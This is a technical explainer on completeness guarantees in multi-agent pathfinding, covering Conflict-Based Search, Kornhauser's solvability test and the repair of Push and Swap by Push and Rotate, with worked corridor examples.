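# Completeness Guarantees in Decentralised Multi-Agent Path Planning

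## What is multi-agent path planning, and what makes it decentralised?

Multi-agent path planning, usually called multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF) in the literature, is the problem of moving several agents from their starting places to their destinations on a shared map without collisions. An agent is anything that moves as one unit and has its own destination, such as a warehouse robot or a soldier in a strategy game. Agents are also called "units", "robots" or "pebbles". The problem arises in video games, traffic control, aviation and robot warehouses (Felner, Stern and colleagues, 2017, *Search-Based Optimal Solvers for the Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problem*).

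Routing a single agent across a known map is easy. The A* algorithm, a standard search method from 1968, finds a shortest path if one exists. Routing several agents is harder because the best path for one can block another. A planner can search over the moves of all the agents together, but this becomes too slow to be practical as the number of agents grows. It can instead break the problem into many small searches, which is fast but can leave agents stuck. Much of the literature calls planners that break the problem up "decentralised". They tend to lack completeness, the guarantee of finding a solution to every problem that has one.

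### The rules of the problem

The usual reference for the definition is Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, who set out to give the field a common vocabulary. An instance of the problem consists of an undirected graph $G = (V, E)$, whose vertices are the places an agent can stand, and $k$ agents, each with a start vertex and a goal vertex. No two agents share a start and no two share a goal. Time runs in discrete steps, and at each step an agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring vertex. Write $\pi_i[x]$ for the vertex of agent $i$ after $x$ steps. In the most common version of the problem, a set of paths is a solution if every agent ends at its goal and no two agents $i$ and $j$ ever break one of two bans:

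- They may not share a vertex, so $\pi_i[x] = \pi_j[x]$ must never hold.
- They may not swap places across an edge. If agent $i$ moves from vertex $u$ to vertex $v$ in some step, agent $j$ may not move from $v$ to $u$ in that step.

A 2025 comparison of solvers, *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms*, still defines the classical problem by these two conflicts. A configuration is the position of every agent at one moment, and a blank is a vertex where no agent stands.

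A very small instance shows the rules at work. Take a corridor of five vertices, 1-2-3-4-5, with a side pocket P that opens only onto vertex 3. Agent A has to go from 1 to 5 and agent B from 5 to 1. They cannot pass each other in the corridor, so one of them has to step into the pocket while the other goes by:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 3 | P | 3 | 4 | 5 |
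| Agent B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two usual measures of a solution's quality are its makespan, the time when the last agent arrives, and its sum of costs, the total of all the agents' arrival times. Here the makespan is 6 steps and the sum of costs is 6 + 5 = 11.

At step 3 in the table, B enters vertex 3 at the same instant that A leaves it. Papers differ on whether to allow this. *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) describes three rules for a chain of agents following one another: forbid it, allow it if the first agent moves into an empty vertex, or allow it even when the chain forms a ring with no empty vertex. According to Stern and colleagues, most search-based work lets agents follow one another, while all the work that treats agents as pebbles on a graph, in the tradition of the 15-puzzle, forbids it. *MAPP* (Wang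 and Botea, 2011) also lets an agent enter only an unoccupied vertex.

Some of these choices affect only the length of a solution. If a chain of agents follows a leader into an empty vertex, they can instead make the same moves one at a time, starting with the leader, and end in the same places. So any instance solvable with following is also solvable without it, as long as no full ring of agents has to rotate. In the corridor, banning following lengthens the shortest solution from 6 steps to 8, because each agent has to wait until vertex 3 is empty before entering it.

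Rotation of a full ring is different, because there is no lead agent to move first. Three agents on a triangle, each with the next vertex clockwise as its goal, finish in one step if rings may rotate and can never move if they may not. Yu and Rus (2012), in *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations*, showed which arrangements rotation can reach when agents fill every vertex. On a single ring of $n$ vertices, it reaches only the $n$ cyclic shifts of the starting order, out of $n!$ arrangements. On any graph that stays connected after the loss of any one vertex, and is not itself a ring, it reaches all of them. Six agents that fill a grid of two rows and three columns can therefore reach all 720 arrangements if rotation is allowed, but cannot move at all if it is not. To interpret a claim that a planner solves every solvable instance, one must therefore know which rule it assumes.

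Whether an instance has a solution can also depend on what happens to agents after they reach their goals. Most work assumes that an agent stays at its goal and blocks it, though some assumes that it vanishes. Suppose the corridor has no pocket, B starts at 1 with goal 5, and A starts at 2 with goal 3. If A stays at its goal, B can never get past, so the instance has no solution. If A vanishes on arrival, B can walk through to 5.

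This model is an idealisation in which every action takes one step and every agent fits on one vertex. A robot wider than a grid cell can collide with another robot on a neighbouring vertex, and a real robot can take longer than planned to move. A guarantee proved for the model therefore applies to a real warehouse only to the extent that the warehouse matches the model.

### How fast the joint search grows

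The direct way to solve an instance is to treat the whole group as one big agent whose position is a configuration, and to run A* on that. The trouble is the number of configurations. Put 10 agents on a map of 100 cells. The first can stand on any of 100 cells, the second on any of the remaining 99, and so on down to 91, which makes

$$100 \times 99 \times \cdots \times 91 = \frac{100!}{90!} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{19}$$

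configurations. One agent alone has 100 positions. A computer that examined a billion configurations a second would need about two thousand years to get through the list, and an eleventh agent would multiply the work by 90. In general $n$ agents on $m$ vertices have $m!/(m-n)!$ configurations, which is less than $m^n$ but of the same order when the map is large and the agents few.

Game maps are larger than 100 cells. *Cooperative Pathfinding* (Silver, 2005) puts the number of configurations of $n$ agents on a 32 × 32 grid at roughly $10^{3n}$, or $10^{300}$ for 100 agents. The number of choices at each step also grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a grid where an agent can move in four directions or wait, 20 agents have up to $5^{20}$ joint moves, about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ (the figure given by Sharon and colleagues is ten times too high). A naive search would have to generate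 all of these to move past the starting configuration.

A* does not visit every configuration, and better versions of it avoid generating most of the useless ones. These improvements make it possible to solve larger instances, but the growth is still exponential. The number of configurations limits only methods that search through them, so it does not prove that finding some solution must take exponential time. When rotations are allowed, Yu and Rus can test in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a solution exists. Finding the *best* solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time on all large instances.

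Separate searches avoid the product. Ten searches over 100 cells cover 1,000 positions in total. If each search also tracks time, so that an agent can avoid a cell when another agent is due there, it works with pairs of a cell and a time step. Over 100 steps, that makes 10,000 pairs per agent and 100,000 for all ten, far fewer than $6.3 \times 10^{19}$. This saving matters when deadlines are short. *Windowed MAPF with Completeness Guarantees* (Veerapaneni, Saleem et al., 2025) mentions a recent competition, the League of Robot Runners, whose entrants had to plan for hundreds of agents within one second.

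### Two meanings of "decentralised"

There are two quite different things one can split up, the computation and the knowledge, and the word "decentralised" has served for both.

Decoupled planning finds the agents' paths through many small searches instead of one joint search, and these can all run on one computer with full information. Silver's WHCA* (Windowed Hierarchical Cooperative A*), for example, plans for one agent at a time and records each planned route in a shared table, which later searches consult. Silver explicitly assumes that every agent has full knowledge of all the others and their planned routes.

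In distributed planning, each agent chooses its own moves with only part of the information. The warehouse robots in Müller (2025), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, are an example. In the paper's grid environments, a learned policy chooses each robot's next move from inputs that include its position, its goal and a view of the cells around it.

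The older literature does not distinguish decoupled from decentralised planning. Silver writes of "decoupled or distributed" approaches. Wang and Botea call both WHCA* and their own earlier method, FAR, decentralised because they replace the global search with a series of smaller ones. FAR guides units along marked directions of flow on the map. Sharon and colleagues, however, discuss the same methods in a survey of centralised algorithms. They consider a setting centralised if one problem solver controls all the agents with full knowledge, even if every agent has its own processor. Felner and colleagues make much the same distinction and add that agents in a distributed setting may be self-interested.

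The same algorithm can therefore be called decentralised in one paper and centralised in another, even when both papers agree on how it works. It is sensible to use "decentralised" for both senses, and "decoupled" or "distributed" where the difference matters, especially when discussing guarantees. When a decoupled planner fails on a solvable instance, the computer had all the information it needed to find a solution, but the method did not use it. In a distributed system, that information may never have been in one place. If A, at one end of the corridor, can see only the next vertex, it cannot work out that B is coming the other way, however much it computes.

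### Deadlock and livelock

Two typical failures of decentralised planners are deadlock and livelock. In a deadlock, agents wait on one another and none can ever move. In a livelock, agents keep moving but never finish, usually because they repeat the same configurations.

Deadlock and livelock are both easy to produce in the corridor. Suppose each agent follows its shortest path and waits whenever another agent stands on its next vertex. A moves to 2 and B to 4. Both now need vertex 3, and A gets there first. A then needs vertex 4, where B stands, and B needs vertex 3, where A stands, so both wait forever. Suppose instead that two agents about to enter the same vertex both step back. From 2 and 4 they retreat to 1 and 5, find the way clear, and advance to 2 and 4 again, repeating this cycle every two steps without end. Müller describes a similar case in a warehouse, where two storage machines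 head for the same shelf location and each keeps backing off for the other.

In 1971, Coffman and colleagues gave four conditions for deadlock in computer science, which also apply easily to moving agents. The first is mutual exclusion, meaning that only one agent fits on a vertex. The second is hold and wait, meaning that an agent keeps its vertex while it waits for the next one. The third is that nothing can force an agent off its vertex, and the fourth is a circle of waiting, such as A waiting for B and B for A. The first two are built into path planning, because an agent always has to stand somewhere. A planner can only prevent the other two, by choosing routes on which no circle forms or by ordering an agent to make way.

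The deadlock above is still solvable. With A at 3 and B at 4, A can step into the pocket and let B through, so the standstill comes entirely from the rule the agents follow. Without the pocket, the agents would end in the same standstill, but no solution would exist. An observer would need the map to tell the two cases apart, since the agents are motionless in both.

A livelock is harder to recognise because the agents keep moving. If their rule is deterministic and depends only on the current configuration, one repeated configuration proves that they will repeat the same cycle forever. In the corridor, which has 30 configurations, a repeat must occur within 30 steps. On the map with $6.3 \times 10^{19}$ configurations, the agents could move for a very long time before repeating one, and an observer could not tell whether they were making slow progress or none.

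In a warehouse, a few deadlocked robots hold up the goods behind them. Müller warns that deadlocks can reduce throughput and, in extreme cases, shut down the whole system, which undermines the purpose of buying robots that run without human help. In a game, units that mill about in a bottleneck look stupid and break the illusion for the player. Silver reports that designers have often had to work around their own pathfinding system to prevent this.

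## What does it mean for a planner to be complete?

Deadlock and livelock are failures of a particular run. Completeness is a property of the planner, and it excludes such failures on every instance that has a solution. Walker and Sturtevant (2024), in *On the Completeness of Conflict-Based Search*, split the definition into two parts. A complete planner must:

- return a solution in finite time if the instance has one;
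- report failure in finite time if it has none.

Some planners can find solutions but cannot report that none exists. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026), in *AOC-CBS*, call a planner "solution complete" if it finds a solution in finite time whenever one exists, regardless of what it does on unsolvable instances. LaValle (2020), on the *Notions of completeness* page of his motion planning textbook, uses "resolution complete" in much the same way for planners that sample a continuous space more and more densely. Such a planner may run forever if there is no solution.

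Reporting failure matters because a user often does not know beforehand whether an instance has a solution. An instance can be unsolvable even if each agent has a path of its own. *LayeredMAPF* (2024), which splits large instances into smaller ones, checks for such paths and includes an instance that passes the check even though one agent always blocks another.

The corridor 1-2-3-4-5 without its pocket is another such instance. Agents A and B have to exchange ends, and each could reach the opposite end in four moves if the other were absent. But two agents on a line cannot pass each other, so A, which starts to the left of B, cannot finish to B's right.

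With the pocket P at vertex 3, the instance is solvable, and B can step aside just as well as A. If B does, A waits one step at vertex 2 while B comes up to vertex 3, and then moves into 3 as B enters the pocket:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent B | 5 | 4 | 3 | P | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A arrives after 5 steps and B after 6. The sum of costs is the same as when A steps aside. No solution has a lower one, because the agent that steps aside needs two extra moves and the other has to wait at least one step to let it reach vertex 3 first.

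### Conflict-Based Search

Sharon and colleagues' Conflict-Based Search (CBS) always finds a solution if one exists, but does not always report failure if there is none. Walker and Sturtevant class CBS as decoupled because it plans for one agent at a time.

CBS searches on two levels. The low level finds a shortest path for one agent, ignoring the others but obeying a list of bans such as "A may not be at vertex 3 at step 2". The high level searches a tree in which each node holds a set of bans and one path per agent. CBS repeatedly takes the open node whose paths have the smallest total length and checks them for collisions. If there are none, it returns the paths. Otherwise it picks a collision and creates two child nodes. One adds a ban on the first agent being at that place at that time, and the other adds the same ban for the second agent. In each child, the low level then finds a new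 path for the agent with the new ban.

In the corridor with the pocket, both agents walk straight ahead in the root node, at a cost of 8, and collide at vertex 3 at step 2. Banning A from that vertex at that step delays A by one step and raises the cost to 9. A and B then try to swap across the edge between 2 and 3, so CBS splits again, this time on that move. It has to work through all the nodes that cost 8, 9 or 10 before it can accept a collision-free one that costs 11, such as the one in the table.

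Sharon and colleagues prove in three steps that CBS finds a solution whenever one exists:

1. A split never loses a solution. The two agents cannot both be at the disputed place, so every solution obeys at least one of the two bans.
2. A child never costs less than its parent, because an extra ban cannot shorten a path, and CBS always takes the cheapest node first.
3. There are only finitely many nodes of any given cost $C$. In such a node every agent is at its goal by step $C$, so no collision can occur later, and a finite map offers only finitely many bans up to that step.

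CBS therefore finishes checking every candidate that ranks ahead of the optimal solution in finite time and then returns that solution, so its answer is always optimal.

If the corridor has no pocket, the same procedure never stops. An agent can always satisfy one more ban by waiting longer or moving back and forth, so there is always another node to expand and the costs keep rising.

A search through configurations does not have this problem. The corridor without the pocket has 20 configurations, and the agents can reach only the 10 in which A is to the left of B. A search that records the configurations it has visited eventually runs out of new ones and reports failure. *LaCAM* (2022) uses this fact to prove completeness. Its algorithm generates the successors of each configuration gradually and reports failure once it has examined every configuration the agents can reach. *Goal-Branching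 LaCAM* (2026) proves completeness for a variant that gives agents temporary goals when they are jammed. CBS cannot run out of states in this way because it tracks time, so it treats the same configuration at steps 10 and 20 as two different states.

The usual remedy is to use another algorithm to determine whether the instance is solvable. Sharon and colleagues suggest running a solvability test before CBS, and *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) does this for a multi-objective version of CBS. One can also run a fast complete algorithm alongside CBS and stop CBS if that algorithm returns failure.

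Walker and Sturtevant instead make CBS complete by itself. If all the agents return to the same vertices with the same relative timing, they have completed a joint loop, and removing it gives a shorter solution. Their method treats a joint loop as a kind of collision and bans it by constraining one agent in each child node, which makes the search tree finite. On a three-vertex corridor where two agents must swap ends, this version of CBS reports failure after 5 high-level expansions. A cruder fix is to stop CBS once its tree is larger than any solvable instance could require, but for the same corridor that limit is on the order of $2^{162}$ nodes.

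In nearly 32,000 runs on standard benchmarks, the addition increased running time by less than 0.01% on average and by about 3% in the worst cases. Joint loops turned up only 29 times, so the addition was rarely needed. The benchmarks contain no unsolvable instances, so a planner can do very well on them without ever having to report failure.

If actions can have any duration, even finding solutions in finite time becomes hard to guarantee. *Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding in Continuous Time* (2025) describes this difficulty for CCBS, a continuous-time version of CBS. Under one splitting rule, a ban removes only one of infinitely many waiting times, so an agent can wait a tiny fraction of a second longer and collide again. There may then be infinitely many nodes between the root and a solution. Another splitting rule removes valid solutions, and CCBS can return a suboptimal one. Combrink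 and colleagues prove that their newer algorithm, AOC-CBS, is solution complete in continuous time, up to the computer's numerical precision. They do not claim that it reports failure when no solution exists.

### Weaker guarantees

Most decentralised planners do not have even the guarantee of CBS. The weaker guarantees that they do have differ in what they give up.

A planner is complete for a class of instances if it is complete on every instance that meets stated conditions. Completeness always has a scope like this. LaValle's textbook, in *6.1 Introduction* (2020), defines it over the space of problems for which an algorithm is designed. For example, the algorithm in *Push and Rotate* is complete for instances with at least two blanks, which include the corridor with the pocket because it has four.

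A complete planner is complete for every class of instances, but a planner can be complete for one class without being complete in general. Wang and Botea prove their planner MAPP complete for a class called SLIDABLE, which requires, among other things, a detour around most of the vertices on each agent's path. The corridor has a solution, but it is not in SLIDABLE because it has no detour around vertices 2 and 4.

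A published claim of completeness for a class of instances can also be wrong. The earlier algorithm Push and Swap was thought to be complete on connected graphs with at least two blanks, but *Push and Rotate* (de Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen) showed that it can fail on some of these instances. Other claims depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. *PRISM* (Lee, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) presents a distributed planner as complete, but assumes that tasks are assigned so that an agent resting at a goal never permanently blocks another agent.

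Some planners give guarantees for individual agents. An agent is provably solvable if the planner certifies, before anything moves, that the agent will reach its goal. Suppose a third agent, C, crosses an open room that has no connection to the corridor. A planner with MAPP's conditions can certify C but neither A nor B. The certificate guarantees that C will reach its goal, but not that the whole instance will be solved. A and B can still pass each other by using the pocket, even though the planner cannot certify them. Such a planner is complete for the class of instances in which it certifies every agent.

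Reachability means that every agent visits its goal at some point, though not necessarily at the same time as the others. Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2020), in *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents*, call this "weak termination", and use "strong termination" for a state in which all agents are at their goals together. Strong termination implies weak termination, but not the reverse. For example, in the corridor without the pocket, A's goal could be 4 and B's goal 2. A can walk to 4 while B stays at 5, then return to 1 so that B can walk to 2. Both agents have then visited their goals, but they can never be there together, because A would have to be to the right of B.

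On that instance a complete planner reports failure and neither agent makes its trip, whereas a planner that guarantees reachability gets both trips done. So neither property implies the other. Which one matters depends on the job. Reachability is usually enough in a warehouse that keeps assigning new destinations, because each robot only has to visit its goal and then move on. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Okumura et al., 2019) proves reachability for the planner PIBT on maps where every edge lies on a ring, which excludes the corridor with or without its pocket.

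Reachability rules out both deadlock and livelock among agents that have yet to visit their goals. Freedom from deadlock alone is a weaker guarantee because it still allows livelock.

Some planners offer only a probabilistic guarantee. LaValle calls a planner "probabilistically complete" if the chance that it finds an existing solution approaches 1 as it draws more samples. The same idea applies to agents that move at random. In the corridor with the pocket, let A and B choose randomly among their collision-free joint moves and stop once both are at their goals. They can reach the goals from any of the 30 configurations, so there is a number of steps $k$ within which they succeed with probability at least some $p > 0$, wherever they begin. After $nk$ steps, the chance that they have not arrived is at most $(1-p)^n$, which tends to zero. But no number of steps guarantees that they arrive,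 so the random rule is not complete. Without the pocket, they never reach their goals and never report failure. LaValle adds that the speed of convergence is the most relevant information, and that it is usually very hard to establish. On a map with $10^{19}$ configurations, the chance of success can tend to 1 but still be negligible after any practical running time.

Safety is the weakest of these guarantees and means only that agents never collide. The other guarantees require a planner to avoid collisions and also deliver its agents, whereas a planner that never moves its agents is safe. It is also common for robots that avoid collisions by reacting to their neighbours to stay safe without reaching their goals. *Distributed Multi-agent Navigation Based on Reciprocal Collision Avoidance* (2021) describes robots that all head for the same narrow passage, slow down to avoid one another, and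 stop in front of it. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) reports that agents under decentralised control more generally can stop short of their goals and stay there until something intervenes.

### Running time and solution length

A complete planner always finishes, but it may take a very long time. Sharon and colleagues show that CBS expands at most $2^{|V| \times C^*}$ tree nodes, where $|V|$ is the number of vertices and $C^*$ is the cost of the best solution. For the corridor with the pocket this is $2^{66}$, or about $7.4 \times 10^{19}$. The actual tree is usually much smaller, but it can still grow exponentially with the number of collisions. Combrink and colleagues criticise an earlier continuous-time solver because it returns nothing until it has found the best solution, which can take impractically long even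 though the time is finite.

A bound on running time is also separate from a bound on solution length. CBS returns an optimal solution but may need exponential time to find it. A modest bound on length also allows very long solutions. BIBOX, an algorithm for very crowded maps, needs a number of steps at most cubic in the number of vertices. When Wang and Botea tried it on a graph of 2,500 locations, it ran for more than ten minutes and its solutions had millions of moves, partly because the instances were so crowded. Wang and Botea therefore give separate bounds for MAPP's running time, memory use and solution length.

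A limit on a planner's running time also limits the length of its solutions, though usually very loosely, because a planner that writes out every move cannot return more moves than it has time to write. A limit on solution length does not limit running time in the same way, since a short solution can still take a long time to find. For agents that plan as they go, the relevant measures are the computing time per step and the number of steps. A robot that picks each move within a millisecond can still be in a livelock and never reach its goal.

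If a complete planner has run for an hour and returned nothing, the user knows that an answer will come, and a time bound would show how long that could take. An incomplete planner with a time bound will stop by a known time, and the user can then try another planner. If the planner is incomplete and has no time bound, the user cannot tell whether it will find a solution in the next minute or run forever, and a second hour without a result would not settle the question. Wang and Botea make this complaint about the older decentralised planners FAR and WHCA*, whose users cannot find out in a reasonable time whether the planner will succeed.

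A user of CBS who does not know whether the instance is solvable has the same difficulty. In practice, people set a time limit. Sharon and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes in their experiments on small grids, and Walker and Sturtevant stopped theirs after 30 seconds. This limits the wait, but if a run times out, the user still does not know whether a solution exists. On the corridor without the pocket, CBS reaches the limit and returns nothing, as it would on a solvable instance that needed more time.

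## What can a planner that sees everything guarantee?

Testing an instance for solvability before running CBS helps only if the test is quick, as it is on undirected graphs. There, a planner that knows the whole map and every agent's start and goal can decide in polynomial time whether a solution exists, and can produce one if it does. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size.

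The result comes from Kornhauser's (1984) MIT master's thesis, *Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs, the Diameter of Permutation Groups, and Applications*, which treats agents as numbered pebbles that move one at a time, and only onto an empty neighbouring vertex. He was thinking of computer memory, where packets of data had to change places in a network of nearly full devices. A conference paper he wrote with Miller and Spirakis the same year presents the work more briefly.

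### Testing for a solution

Kornhauser's test does not search through configurations. It uses only the shape of the map, the starts and goals, and the number of blanks, $m$. On a connected map of $n$ vertices with at least two blanks, it works as follows:

1. Starting from the goal configuration, move agents until they occupy the same set of vertices as at the start. This is always possible in fewer than $n^2$ moves. Agents can undo any move on an undirected graph, so the change does not affect whether a solution exists. It remains to find out whether the right agent can get to each vertex.
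2. Divide the map into regions within which agents can trade places. A part that stays connected after the loss of any one vertex, such as an open room, lies within one region. Two junctions (vertices with three or more neighbours) at the ends of a corridor share a region if the corridor has at most $m-2$ edges.
3. Assign each agent to the region that it can never leave, or to the stretch of corridor where it is stuck. If a region holds different agents at the start and at the goal, or if the stuck agents differ or change order, there is no solution.
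4. Otherwise there is a solution, unless the whole map is a single ring. Agents on a ring can never overtake each other, so their order around it must already be right.

The limit of $m-2$ comes from counting blanks (empty vertices). An agent that crosses a corridor of $L$ edges and steps off beyond the far junction needs $L+1$ blanks ahead of it, because it cannot pass anyone on the way. It also left a blank behind when it stepped onto the near junction, so the crossing takes $L+2$ blanks.

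The corridor with the pocket has one junction, vertex 3. With only A and B on it, there are four blanks and neither agent is stuck. If a third agent, D, stands at vertex 2, three blanks remain, and the agents can still get from any of the 120 configurations to any other. If a fourth agent, E, stands at vertex 4, D and E can trade places by using the pocket, but A at vertex 1 and B at vertex 5 cannot. D has to leave the left arm before A can reach vertex 3. When A gets there, both blanks are behind it, at 1 and 2, while 4, 5 and P are full, so A can only turn back. The test detects this by counting, without trying any moves.

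With a single blank, whether a solution exists can depend on parity. Wilson settled this case in 1974 for maps that stay connected when any one vertex is removed. On a grid, whose cells can be coloured like a chessboard, agents can reach only the arrangements that differ from the start by an even number of swaps. This is why half of the scrambled positions of the 15-puzzle have no solution. On maps that cannot be coloured this way, agents can reach every arrangement. The exceptions to Wilson's theorem are plain rings and one map of seven vertices, a hexagon with an extra vertex linking two opposite corners. For other maps with one blank, Kornhauser applies Wilson's criterion to each part separately.

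Kornhauser also shows that a solution needs at most on the order of $n^3$ moves. With two or more blanks, any two agents in a region can trade places in at most on the order of $n^2$ moves, and fewer than $n$ such trades produce any rearrangement. The $n^3$ bound also holds with one blank.

A family of ring-shaped puzzles shows that the cubic bound is the best possible in general. Each puzzle has $2i$ pebbles and one blank, and allows only two useful manoeuvres: turning the ring, and swapping two neighbouring pebbles at one particular spot. The pebbles form $i$ pairs. The two pebbles in each pair start on opposite sides of the ring, $i$ places apart, and must end side by side, so the sum of the distances within pairs must fall from $i^2$ to $i$. A swap lowers this sum by at most 2, so the puzzle takes at least $(i^2-i)/2$ swaps. The ring has to turn between swaps, which takes on the order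 of $i$ moves, so the total grows as $i^3$.

Researchers in robotics and AI overlooked this work for a long time. Röger and Helmert (2012), in *Non-optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding is Solved (Since 1984)*, quote three recent groups who had described the classification of tractable cases as unfinished. They suggest that the work was overlooked because the conference paper was sketchy and referred to a final version that never appeared, and because the method was scattered through group-theoretic proofs, so readers had to reconstruct the algorithm themselves. As far as they knew, nobody had ever implemented it in full. The test for whether a solution exists has since become faster. According to the journal version of *Push and Rotate*, Goraly and Hassin showed in 2010 that it can be done in linear time.

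### What remains hard

Kornhauser's solutions can be much longer than necessary, and finding short ones is far harder. Goldreich's *Finding the Shortest Move-Sequence in the Graph-Generalized 15-Puzzle is NP-Hard*, completed in July 1984, proves the result stated in its title. Wang and Botea report that deciding whether a solution of at most $k$ moves exists is NP-complete, and that minimising the makespan is just as hard. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard one for which a proposed answer is quick to check.) The problem remains hard even if only one robot has a goal and all the others are obstacles that may move aside.

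Accepting a nearly optimal solution does not always make planning easier. *Inapproximability of Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems* (Tan and Grastien, 2025) gives limits on approximating the makespan and the number of agents that reach their goals.

The size of the agents matters too. For rectangles of different sizes moving inside a box, even deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. *Multi-Agent Path Finding For Large Agents Is Intractable* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for pathfinding. So the quick test is reliable only for robots that fit on their vertices, as the standard model assumes.

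Deciding whether an instance is solvable is NP-hard when agents may travel along edges in only one direction, as Nebel (2019) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs*. On an undirected graph, agents can retrace their steps, so no move can make a solvable instance unsolvable. On a directed graph, an agent may enter a dead end and never get out. *The Small Solution Hypothesis for MAPF on Strongly Connected Directed Graphs* (2022) later proved that solvable instances have solutions of polynomial length if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every vertex can reach every other along the arrows. This completed the proof that the general problem on directed graphs is NP-complete. Nebel cites a polynomial-time method for strongly connected graphs that also stay connected after the loss of any one vertex, provided that at least two vertices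 are unoccupied. A warehouse with one-way aisles may or may not meet these conditions.

### Push and Swap

*Efficient and Complete Centralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Luna and Bekris, 2011) presents Push and Swap, an algorithm much easier to program than the method in Kornhauser's proofs. It takes the agents one at a time, in any order, and uses two main operations to move each one along a shortest path to its goal.

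If another agent occupies the next vertex, Push finds a path from that vertex to the nearest blank and shifts every agent on the path one step along it. Push is not allowed to move agents that have already reached their goals.

Swap takes over when push fails. It makes two neighbouring agents change places and leaves everyone else where they were. The exchange needs a vertex with at least three neighbours. In the corridor, suppose that A goes first. A walks to vertex 4 and meets B at 5. B cannot move aside, because vertex 5 is a dead end and A stands in the only way out. The algorithm then swaps them:

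1. It moves the pair to the nearest junction, with A at 3 and B at 4.
2. It makes sure that two other neighbours of the junction are empty. Here 2 and P already are.
3. A steps into P, B passes through 3 to 2, A returns through 3 to 4, and B moves back to 3.
4. It reverses the moves of step 1 with the two agents' roles exchanged, which puts A at 5 and B at 4.

B then walks to vertex 1. The solution takes 16 moves. Luna and Bekris add a smoothing step, which looks for agents that leave a vertex and return to it before another agent has used it. It keeps those agents where they are instead. Here it cuts the solution to 10 moves, the fewest possible.

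A swap can dislodge an agent that had already reached its goal. Another operation, called resolve, then has to move the agent that now occupies that goal so that the dislodged agent can return.

Luna and Bekris published a proof that Push and Swap is complete whenever a connected graph has at least two empty vertices. In their experiments, the algorithm solved every random instance, including 100 robots on a grid in about 4.5 seconds.

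### Where the proof went wrong, and the repair

The proof was wrong. The conference version of *Push and Rotate* gives counterexamples of four kinds:

- **Rings.** Two neighbouring agents on a ring of five vertices have each other's positions as goals. One can take a single step and the other can go the long way round. Push and Swap sends the first agent to its goal and then tries to send the second one back by the shorter route, straight through the first. There is no junction for a swap, so it reports failure.
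- **Long corridors.** An agent that arrives early can block a junction that others still need, and they may be unable to swap with it.
- **Clearing a junction.** The routine that empties two neighbours of a junction covers only two of the four cases that can occur.
- **Nested repairs.** One call to resolve can trigger another. This can leave a dislodged agent two steps from its goal, although the routine assumes that it is only one step away.

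The corridor with four agents shows the second fault. A, D, E and B start at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and their goals are 3, 4, P and 5. If Push and Swap takes A first, it pushes D into the pocket and settles A at 3. D now has to get past A, but it may not push A, and they can't swap because A can never get beyond the junction. Push and Swap therefore reports that there is no solution, although one exists in which D and E trade places, E steps into the pocket, and A walks to 3.

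Luna and Bekris's proof treats a failed swap as evidence that the instance is unsolvable, but this inference holds only if the algorithm has processed the agents in a suitable order. Luna and Bekris correctly point out that the agents can reverse their moves from any configuration they have reached, so a solvable instance stays solvable. But Push and Swap never pushes an agent off its goal, so it cannot use this reversibility.

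*Push and Rotate*, by De Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen, repairs each of these faults. On a ring, its algorithm picks a path that avoids agents already at their goals, and its rewritten clearing routine covers all four cases. For long corridors, it draws on Kornhauser's work. The algorithm divides the map into regions, reports failure at once if an agent's start and goal are in different regions, and works out which regions it has to finish before others. Agents that belong to no region come last. In the example above, A belongs to no region, so D and E go first and the algorithm succeeds.

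The new operation, rotate, replaces the nested repairs. The algorithm records the trail along which it has dislodged agents. If an agent's next vertex is already on the trail, the trail has closed into a ring, and moving every agent on it one step forward returns the dislodged agents to their goals. If the ring is full, one agent first steps off it and the agent behind takes its place. The two then swap, which leaves the follower outside the ring. The agents on the ring now advance one at a time into the gap, and the follower re-enters last.

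With these changes, Push and Rotate is complete for graphs with at least two blanks in each connected part. On a map of 14,098 locations from the game *Baldur's Gate II*, it brought 2,000 agents to their goals in about 184,000 moves, compared with about 498,000 for MAPP. For 1,000 agents it took 4 seconds, compared with 1 second for FAR, 10 for MAPP and 60 for WHCA*, although the times were not measured on the same computer. But its solutions move one agent at a time, so agents that could travel simultaneously have to wait unless a later step schedules their moves in parallel.

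Alotaibi (2019), in *A Complete Multi-Robot Path-Planning Algorithm*, describes Push and Spin, a successor to the rule that lets full rings rotate. She reports a proof that Push and Spin solves every instance that passes a solvability test.

BIBOX, which Surynek published in 2009, accepts fewer maps. It needs a graph that stays connected when any one vertex is removed, and at least two blanks, though a later version needs only one. The corridor fails this condition because removing vertex 3 disconnects it. A map that meets the condition consists of a ring with a series of "handles" attached, each a path that leaves the structure and rejoins it elsewhere. BIBOX fills the outermost handle with the agents that belong there, ignores that handle afterwards, and continues inwards. Wang and Botea found that its solutions on crowded maps can run to millions of moves. In experiments by De Wilde and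 his co-authors, BIBOX did better than Push and Rotate on random graphs that met its condition, and worse on grids.

### Commitment and information

On undirected graphs with at least two blanks, Push and Rotate solves every solvable instance without joint search. So when a decoupled planner with the same information gets stuck on such a graph, the cause must be an earlier choice that it does not revise. Push and Swap failed this way with A at vertex 3, even though it had every agent's position and goal.

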